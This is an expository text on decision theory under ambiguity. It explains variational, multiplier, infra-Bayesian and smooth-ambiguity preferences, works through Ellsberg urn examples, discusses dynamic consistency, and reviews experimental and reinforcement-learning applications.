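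Multiplier preferences can still express a dislike of unknown odds compared with known ones. Strzalecki's example has one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. In the model, a bet on the first urn is the same fifty-fifty lottery in every state and is worth 1/2. The payoff of a bet on the second urn depends on the state, and at θ = 1 the bet is worth 0.38. We can therefore estimate θ from what people would pay to exchange one bet for the other. Without lotteries of known odds for comparison, we couldn't distinguish distrust of q from ordinary risk aversion.

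### Planning ahead

An agent that plans needs a cost function for each stage. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, show when an agent who updates every p by Bayes's rule is dynamically consistent. If one piece of news G arrives before the final outcome, the condition is

c(p) = β · Σ p(G) · c_G(p_G) + min c(p′), over all p′ that give each piece of news the same chance as p.

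Here p_G is p updated on G, c_G is the cost function that applies after G, and β is the discount factor. The right-hand side is Nature's total cost if it chooses the lowest-cost suitable p′ today and changes to p_G once the news arrives. Under the condition, Nature cannot reduce its cost by doing this, so Maccheroni and colleagues call it the *no-gain condition*. When the only costs are 0 and infinity, it reduces to rectangularity.

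Relative entropy satisfies the condition regardless of the order in which news arrives. The relative entropy of p from q is the relative entropy between the probabilities they give to the news, plus the average relative entropy between their updated probabilities afterwards. These match the two terms on the right. The only adjustment needed is for θ, measured in each period's own units of utility, to grow by a factor of 1/β per period. The cost function behind mean-variance preferences, which subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, fails the condition.

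In the urn, consistency and Ellsberg's choices still conflict. An entropy penalty on all three colours is consistent but cannot produce those choices. The version that fixes the chance of red does produce them. Like Ellsberg's set under the maxmin rule, however, it is consistent if the agent first learns whether the ball is red, but not if the agent first learns whether it is yellow. A designer can avoid such failures by working backwards from the end and choosing, at each point, any cost function for the next piece of news. The formula then combines these functions into a consistent whole.

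Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study an agent who faces the same uncertainty afresh in every period and values a plan recursively, as today's utility plus β times a valuation of what follows. They prove that if the agent's preferences also satisfy the hedging axiom and *state monotonicity*, they must be variational. State monotonicity requires the agent to prefer one plan to another if its whole stream of outcomes is better in every state.

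The main step is to compare k extra units of utility today with k/β extra units tomorrow in every state. The two plans have the same discounted total in each state, so state monotonicity makes them equally good. The recursive formula adds today's k to the plan's value. A sure gain tomorrow must therefore also add a fixed amount without changing the agent's caution, which is the property expressed by weak certainty independence.

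The theorem matters because recursion makes long plans computable and state monotonicity looks harmless. Marinacci and colleagues describe a way to avoid its conclusion, in which the agent must prefer one plan to another only if it is better in every state *and* at every date. The agent may then become less cautious as it becomes better off, like many of Baillon and Placido's subjects. The drawback is that the agent may rank two plans differently even if they give the same total utility in every state.

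### Robust control and reinforcement learning

Hansen and Sargent's penalty comes from *robust control*, the design of controllers that perform acceptably even when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. A related approach sets a limit on R(p‖q) and takes the worst case within it, which is a maxmin rule. Strzalecki notes that applied work uses the penalty instead because it is easier to handle. A robust planner can keep the ordinary step-by-step method and replace the average value of the possible next situations, E_q[V′], with −θ · log E_q[exp(−V′/θ)].

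Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, often applies the same penalty to the agent's behaviour. In its regularized form, the agent chooses probabilities π for its actions to maximise E_π[r] − τ · R(π‖π₀), where r is the estimated reward of each action, π₀ is a reference policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum is τ · log E_π₀[exp(r/τ)], which is Hansen and Sargent's identity with the signs reversed. It is at least as high as the average reward under π₀, because here the agent itself tilts the probabilities, towards actions with higher estimated rewards.

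The regularized objective nevertheless has a cautious reading. For any π,

E_π[r] − τ · R(π‖π₀) = min { E_π[r − d] + τ · log E_π₀[exp(d/τ)] }, over all functions d of the action.

The agent acts as though an opponent could reduce each action's reward by d, at a cost given by the second term. A penalty on the policy therefore guards against errors in the rewards, while Hansen and Sargent's penalty guards against errors in the probabilities.

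### When every model is wrong

Multiplier preferences start from a single best guess, but a decision maker may have several models and fully trust none of them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, let Q be a set of models that each have some scientific or practical rationale. The cost of any p is then its distance from the nearest model:

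c(p) = min c(p, q), over all q in Q.

The probabilities outside Q have no rationale of their own and serve as a "protective belt" around the models. If distance is measured by relative entropy, the agent can compute the multiplier value under each q in Q and take the lowest.

Suppose Q is Ellsberg's set and θ = 1. Then "red" is worth 0.24 and "blue" 0, while "blue or yellow" is worth 0.55 and "red or yellow" 0.24. The agent again makes Ellsberg's choices, although the penalty now applies to all three colours. The agent values "red" and "blue or yellow" below the 1/3 and 2/3 they are worth under the maxmin rule, because this agent also doubts the count of red balls.

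On this view, a maxmin agent worries about which model is right but not about whether all of them are wrong. The *Online Appendix for "Making Decisions under Model Misspecification"* proves that an agent of this kind has no worry that all the models are wrong exactly when full certainty independence holds. An observer could therefore detect this worry by changing the stakes.

### Infra-Bayesianism

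A learning agent faces an extreme form of this problem, because the real world contains the agent itself and is too complex for any hypothesis the agent can compute to describe it exactly. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning agents for this situation. Vanessa Kosoy originated it (see her interview in Filan 2021) and developed it with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes hypotheses that describe only some property of the environment, such as "every other bit is 0". Each hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probabilities with that property, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

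To make updating work, the theory adds two numbers to each probability p, a scale λ and a constant b, neither of them negative. The value of an act, with utilities between 0 and 1, is

V(f) = min { λ · E_p[u(f)] + b }, over all pairs (λp, b) in the set.

If λ is 1 in every pair that can affect the minimum, this is the variational formula. The cost c(p) is the smallest constant paired with p, or infinity if p is in no such pair. The theory requires the set to be closed and convex, which makes c convex. It also requires an act with utility 0 in every state to have value 0, so the lowest cost is 0. If the relevant constants are also all 0, the rule is maxmin. When λ varies across these pairs, a sure gain of k adds λk to each pair's value, so weak certainty independence can fail.

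The constants record what the agent would have gained if it had observed something else. After an observation, the agent restricts each p to the states that remain possible and adds to b the expected utility of its plan in the states it has ruled out. It then rescales the pairs to a standard form.

In the earlier example, the agent planned to take "blue or yellow" but wanted to switch to "red or yellow" on hearing that the ball was not yellow. If x is the chance of blue, the news leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and x on blue. The constant is 2/3 − x, because both bets would have won on yellow. "Blue or yellow" is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which is 1/3 at its lowest. Both values are the same as before the news, so the agent now keeps to the plan, and nobody has to enlarge the set to make it rectangular.

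The drawback is that the agent's later beliefs depend on which bets it was choosing between. After learning that the ball is not yellow, this agent acts as though the urn held 60 blue balls. If it had been choosing between "red" and "blue", which both lose if the ball is yellow, the constants would all be 0 and it would act as though there were no blue balls.

In an example by Kosoy and Appel, the update creates a cost function. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails" in one of two environments. The first pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says, but after heads it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" whichever side lands, which earns at least 0.5 on average. After heads, an agent that ignored the tails branch would be indifferent, since each answer earns 0 in one of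 the environments. With the constants included (0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second), "tails" is worth 0.5 and "heads" 0.25. After rescaling, both environments have λ = 1, with a cost of 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, so this is a variational rule. The scales match because both environments give heads the same probability, but in general they can differ.

Kosoy and Appel keep a minimum because they want guarantees. If the true environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value, and usually higher, because the environment is not actually chosen to minimize it. An alpha-maxmin value gives no such guarantee when α is below 1.

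Taking the minimum is also useful when environments respond to a prediction of the agent's policy. The set then contains one environment for each policy a predictor might expect, and in each of them the agent gets an enormous reward if it ever acts against the prediction. The worst case is therefore an environment in which the prediction is correct, provided the agent would have had a chance to act against a wrong one. As a result, the agent plans as though the predictor knew its policy. If the rule gave the best case any weight, these imaginary rewards could dominate the agent's choice.

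## Smooth ambiguity: a cautious average over probabilities

Under each of the rules so far, an act's value depends on one or two extreme cases. The smooth ambiguity model uses every candidate probability, weighted by how plausible the agent finds it. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give an act f the value

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[u(f)]), summed over all candidate probabilities p.

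The agent first computes the act's expected utility under each candidate p. It then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages the transformed values using the *second-order probability* μ, a probability distribution over the candidates. If φ is concave, a shortfall under one candidate counts for more than an equal gain under an equally plausible one, so the agent dislikes ambiguity. If φ is convex, the agent seeks ambiguity. If φ is linear, only the average of the candidates matters, and the rule is expected utility.

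Suppose μ gives a weight of 1/2 to "no blue balls" and 1/2 to "60 blue balls", and φ(x) = −exp(−κx), where a higher κ means more curvature. "Blue" has an expected utility of 0 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Its *sure equivalent*, the sure utility that the agent finds exactly as good, is

φ⁻¹(V("blue")) = −(1/κ) · log[½ + ½ · exp(−2κ/3)].

| Bet | κ near 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | κ = 20 | κ very large |
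|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Blue" | 1/3 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "Red or yellow" | 2/3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1/3 |
| "Blue or yellow" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent makes Ellsberg's choices at every positive κ. Unlike a maxmin agent, it takes into account how plausible each possible number of blue balls is. If μ gave "60 blue balls" a weight of 0.9, "blue" would be worth 0.40 at κ = 5, while a maxmin agent would still value it at 0.

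### Bets on which probability is right

In the 2003 working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. The first is that the agent ranks lotteries with known odds by expected utility, which gives u. The second is that the agent also ranks bets on which probability is right by expected utility, using a single probability distribution μ and a separate utility function v. The third is that the agent ranks each act exactly as it ranks a particular bet of this kind. If the right probability is p, the bet pays the sure amount that the agent would accept in place of the act if p were known to be right.

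The function φ then converts u into v. It is concave exactly when the agent is more risk averse about which probability is right than about lotteries. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but treats this guess more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery.

Such bets let an observer tell Anna and Ben apart. Suppose Anna has counted 15 blue balls and 15 yellow. She splits μ equally between 15 and 45 blue balls in all, and has a κ of about 4.2. Ben splits μ equally between 0 and 60 and has a κ of 1. Both value "blue" at 0.28 and "red or yellow" at 0.61. Yet a bet that the urn holds fewer than 15 blue balls is worthless to Anna but not to Ben. Klibanoff and colleagues also assume that u and v stay the same when the candidates change. An observer who knows Anna's φ can then predict her choices after she learns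 more about the urn.

### The exponential case

With an exponential φ, the entropy identity behind multiplier preferences applies again, this time to distributions over compositions of the urn:

−(1/κ) · log E_μ[exp(−κ · E_p[u(f)])] = min { E_ν[E_p[u(f)]] + (1/κ) · R(ν‖μ) }, over all second-order probabilities ν.

For "blue" at κ = 1, Nature lowers the weight on "60 blue balls" from 0.50 to 0.34. This reduces expected utility to 0.23 and adds a cost of 0.05, for a total of 0.28. Expected utility depends on ν only through the average probability p it implies. If c(p) is the lowest cost of any ν with that average, the right-hand side is the variational formula. Under multiplier preferences, an infinite cost was needed to keep the chance of red at 1/3. Here every composition with positive weight under μ has 30 red balls, so Nature cannot change that chance.

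The identity also shows why the rule approaches maxmin over the probabilities that μ supports as κ grows. Putting all the weight on "no blue balls" carries a penalty of (log 2)/κ, or about 0.69/κ. This penalty shrinks toward zero as κ grows, as does the penalty for any other candidate to which μ gives positive weight. The same penalty limits the value of "blue". At κ = 1, a bet on blue that yields 1,000 units of utility is worth no more than a sure 0.69.

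An exponential φ keeps the agent's caution constant as the agent becomes better off. A logarithmic φ makes the agent less cautious as the agent becomes better off, which is how many of Baillon and Placido's subjects behaved. But Marinacci, Principi and Stanca prove that a recursive agent that also satisfies state monotonicity must have variational preferences, so such an agent's φ cannot be logarithmic.

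### Epstein's paradox

In 2010 Larry Epstein published two thought experiments that challenge the model. One challenges the assumption that people follow expected utility when they bet on which probability is right. If poor information makes people wary of betting on an urn's colours, it should also make them wary of some bets on its composition.

Suppose someone drew a ball from a second urn of Ellsberg's kind before filling the first. They put no blue balls in the first urn if the drawn ball was red, 60 if it was blue and 30 if it was yellow. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices about the second urn will make the same choices when betting on the first urn's composition, and no single μ fits those choices. An observer who estimated μ from such bets anyway would mistake some of the agent's caution for belief, and so would fail to separate the two.

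Klibanoff and colleagues replied in 2012 that this poses no difficulty for the model. Once people can bet on the composition, it belongs in the description of the state, and μ should cover the possible probabilities of each composition. In the example, μ would describe the contents of the second urn. The reply is consistent, but it still assumes that the agent has a single probability, now at a higher level, and the separation of belief from attitude depends on the modeller choosing the right level.

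In his other thought experiment, Epstein asks whether an agent that dislikes ambiguity should want to spread a bet over two independent sources of it. *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2019) reports an experiment on a version of this question with 97 students at Tilburg University. A deck held five black cards and five red. Two draws, with replacement, from a bag of numbered balls determined how many of the black cards were spades and how many of the red cards were hearts. The students knew that every ball was numbered 1 or 4, but not how many balls had each number.

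One bet paid €20 on a spade and another paid €20 on a heart. In a mixed bet, a die roll decided which of the two applied. The chances of winning were:

| Bet | 1 spade, 1 heart | 1 spade, 4 hearts | 4 spades, 1 heart | 4 spades, 4 hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spade | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

All three bets have the same lowest and highest chance, so an alpha-maxmin agent is indifferent among them. A smooth-ambiguity agent with a concave φ prefers the mixed bet, because its chances are less spread out. With equal weights on the four decks and κ = 5, the mixed bet is worth 0.22 and the other two are each worth 0.20.

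### What the experiments found

Cubitt and colleagues classified the students by comparing how much each student valued a bet on black, whose odds were known, and a similar bet on "club or heart". By this measure, 31 students disliked ambiguity, 16 sought it and 50 were neutral. The 31 who disliked ambiguity valued the mixed bet at €1.06 more, on average, than the two simple bets. In a control condition, where a single draw fixed both numbers and mixing therefore provided no hedge, the difference was only €0.12.

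Individually, 21 of the 31 valued the mixed bet more, as the smooth model predicts, while seven valued it less. Only three showed the exact indifference that alpha-maxmin predicts. Exact indifference was a reasonable test, since 71 of the 97 students expressed it by giving identical values to the two simple bets. The smooth model did worse among the 16 students who sought ambiguity. It predicts that they would value the mixed bet less, but nine of them valued it more.

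The result counts against maxmin and alpha-maxmin but not against variational preferences in general, because the exponential smooth rule is variational and also favours the mixed bet.

In a follow-up with 86 students, the experimenters publicly filled the bag with equal numbers of 1s and 4s, so every chance was known. Both models then predict indifference between the bets on black and on "club or heart", but 20 students still preferred the first and 16 the second. Some of what looks like aversion to ambiguity may therefore be discomfort with multi-stage odds. However, comparisons with the control condition showed no significant preference for the mixed bet in this group, so multi-stage odds probably do not explain the main result.

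David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv tested the models with portfolio choices in 2014. Their participants divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid if a ball drawn from a three-colour urn had a particular colour, at prices that varied from one decision to the next. A maxmin agent's worst case depends on which of the two ambiguous assets it holds more of, so it holds equal amounts of both over a range of prices. A smooth agent adjusts its holdings with every change in price. Cubitt and colleagues report that 72.7% of the participants were neutral towards ambiguity or close to it. They also point out that the design's qualitative patterns cannot distinguish a smooth agent that dislikes ambiguity from an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

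When Ahn and colleagues estimated φ, they assumed that every participant had a uniform μ, so any error in that assumption would distort their estimates. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, estimated μ as well. Their subjects bet on a bag that held either seven orange balls and three blue or the reverse, and had partial information about which. Someone who thinks the mostly orange bag more likely values a bet on orange more and a bet on blue less, whereas caution lowers both values, so the researchers could estimate both μ and φ from the two bets. On average, caution about ambiguity reduced the subjects' valuations about as much as caution about risk did. The method works because the experimenters told everyone which two compositions were possible. Without that information, bets on colours alone would again fail to distinguish Anna from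 Ben.

### New evidence and plans

The smooth rule can violate dynamic consistency in the same way as the maxmin rule. With κ = 5, the agent initially prefers "blue or yellow", worth 2/3, to "red or yellow", worth 0.46. The news "not yellow" is three times as likely with 60 blue balls as with none, so Bayes's rule changes μ to 1/4 on "no blue balls" and 3/4 on "60 blue balls". "Blue or yellow" is now worth 0.26 and "red or yellow" 0.39, so the agent wants to switch. Before the news arrives, the agent would pay up to 0.20 not to hear it.

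In 2009 Klibanoff and colleagues published a recursive version of the rule that avoids such reversals. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, set it out for a single piece of news. The agent first finds the act's sure equivalent W_G after each possible piece of news G. It then treats these numbers as the payoffs of a bet on the news:

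W = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(p) · φ( Σ p(G) · W_G ) ).

The inner sum runs over the pieces of news and the outer one over the candidate probabilities. The recursive agent is consistent by construction, but in the urn it gives up one of Ellsberg's preferences, because it values "blue or yellow" at only 0.38 and "red or yellow" at 0.50. It no longer takes into account that an urn with few yellow balls must have many blue ones. The smallest rectangular set had the same effect on the maxmin agent for the same reason.

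Savochkin and colleagues ask when the original formula, applied once to the whole plan, is already consistent. They also require later choices not to depend on outcomes that can no longer occur. For a smooth, strictly concave φ, and under a technical condition on μ, they find that both requirements hold in only three cases. In the first, the agent knows the chance of each piece of news, as when it first learns whether the ball is red. In the second, the news removes all ambiguity. In the third, φ is exponential and the agent's ranking of acts after the news does not depend on how likely the news was.

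The requirement on the ranking is hard to meet because an exponential φ makes the agent more cautious about larger stakes. Expected utility multiplies the outcomes after G by the chance of G, so a higher chance of G has the same effect as a higher κ. The ranking stays the same only if the candidates that make G more likely also leave less ambiguity after it. In Savochkin and colleagues' example, the chance of G is 1/3 or 2/3. If it is 1/3, one of the two remaining states has a probability of 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weights. If it is 2/3, the same state has a probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, as though the agent had averaged two independent draws from the first distribution. Real evidence will seldom produce beliefs that fit this pattern.

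Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, keep the original formula and change how the agent updates μ. They require only that the act the agent planned to choose is still the best one after the news. If g is that act and E is the news, their *smooth rule* multiplies each candidate's Bayesian weight by

φ′(E_p[u(g)]) / φ′(E_p[u(g) | E]),

where φ′ is the slope of φ, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the example with κ = 5, an agent that planned to take "blue or yellow" gives "no blue balls" a weight of 0.01 after hearing "not yellow", instead of the Bayesian 0.25, and it keeps to its plan. If it had been choosing between "red" and "blue", and planned to take "red", the same news would have raised that weight to 0.90.

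Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this is the only dynamically consistent rule within a large class of rules that reweight Bayes's rule. It also gives the same result regardless of the order in which news arrives. But the updated μ depends on κ and on the available options, so after the first piece of news it no longer describes only belief.

### Posteriors over models

For a Bayesian learning agent that does not know which model of its environment is correct, a natural candidate for μ is the *posterior*, its probability distribution over models given the data so far. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes an agent that uses its posterior without aversion to ambiguity, which corresponds to a linear φ. A concave φ would make such an agent cautious about differences between the models.

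Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, apply this idea to distributionally robust optimization, which means fitting a model so that it performs acceptably even if the data are unrepresentative of their source. The usual method guards against the worst distribution in some set. They use the smooth formula instead and take μ from a *Dirichlet process*, a standard Bayesian prior over whole distributions. Its parameters are a guess p₀ and the number of observations, a, that the guess is worth. After n observations, the average distribution under the posterior gives weight n/(n + a) to the observed frequencies and a/(n + a) to p₀.

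With a linear φ, the method minimises the average loss under this blend. For a cautious agent φ must now be convex, since a high loss is bad. With φ(x) = exp(κx) and a small κ, the agent minimises approximately

average loss + (κ/2) · (variance of the loss) / (n + a + 1),

with the average and the variance both taken under the blend. The extra term penalises models whose loss varies a lot from one observation to the next, and it fades as data accumulate.

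*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar pattern for an agent in a Markov decision process that applies a risk measure, instead of φ, to its posterior. With enough data, the agent underestimates the true value on average, by an amount that grows with its aversion and shrinks with more data. The algorithms were more robust than ordinary posterior sampling, especially when data were scarce.

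A posterior also avoids the main weakness of prior-by-prior updating, because models that predict the evidence badly lose weight. But the smooth rule guards only against uncertainty about which candidate model is right, so the agent becomes less cautious as its posterior concentrates, even if every model it considers is wrong.

A designer who adopts the rule must still choose φ, and the choice matters most when stakes are large. Suppose a bet on blue pays 30 and μ is again split between 0 and 60 blue balls, so the average expected utility is 10. With an exponential φ and κ = 1, the bet is worth 0.69. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, consider φ(x) = x − exp(−x), which is concave but becomes almost straight as x grows. With this φ, the bet is worth about 9.5.

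Chambers and Echenique prove that for acts with no negative payoffs, the value under this φ never differs by more than 1 from expected utility under the average probability, however large the stakes. An agent with this φ could therefore maximise expected utility and lose at most one unit. No such bound exists for the maxmin rule, because its gap from expected utility grows in proportion to the stakes. They argue that expected utility is a good approximation everywhere only for an agent whose aversion to ambiguity fades at high stakes. They do not claim that people stop caring about ambiguity when stakes are high.
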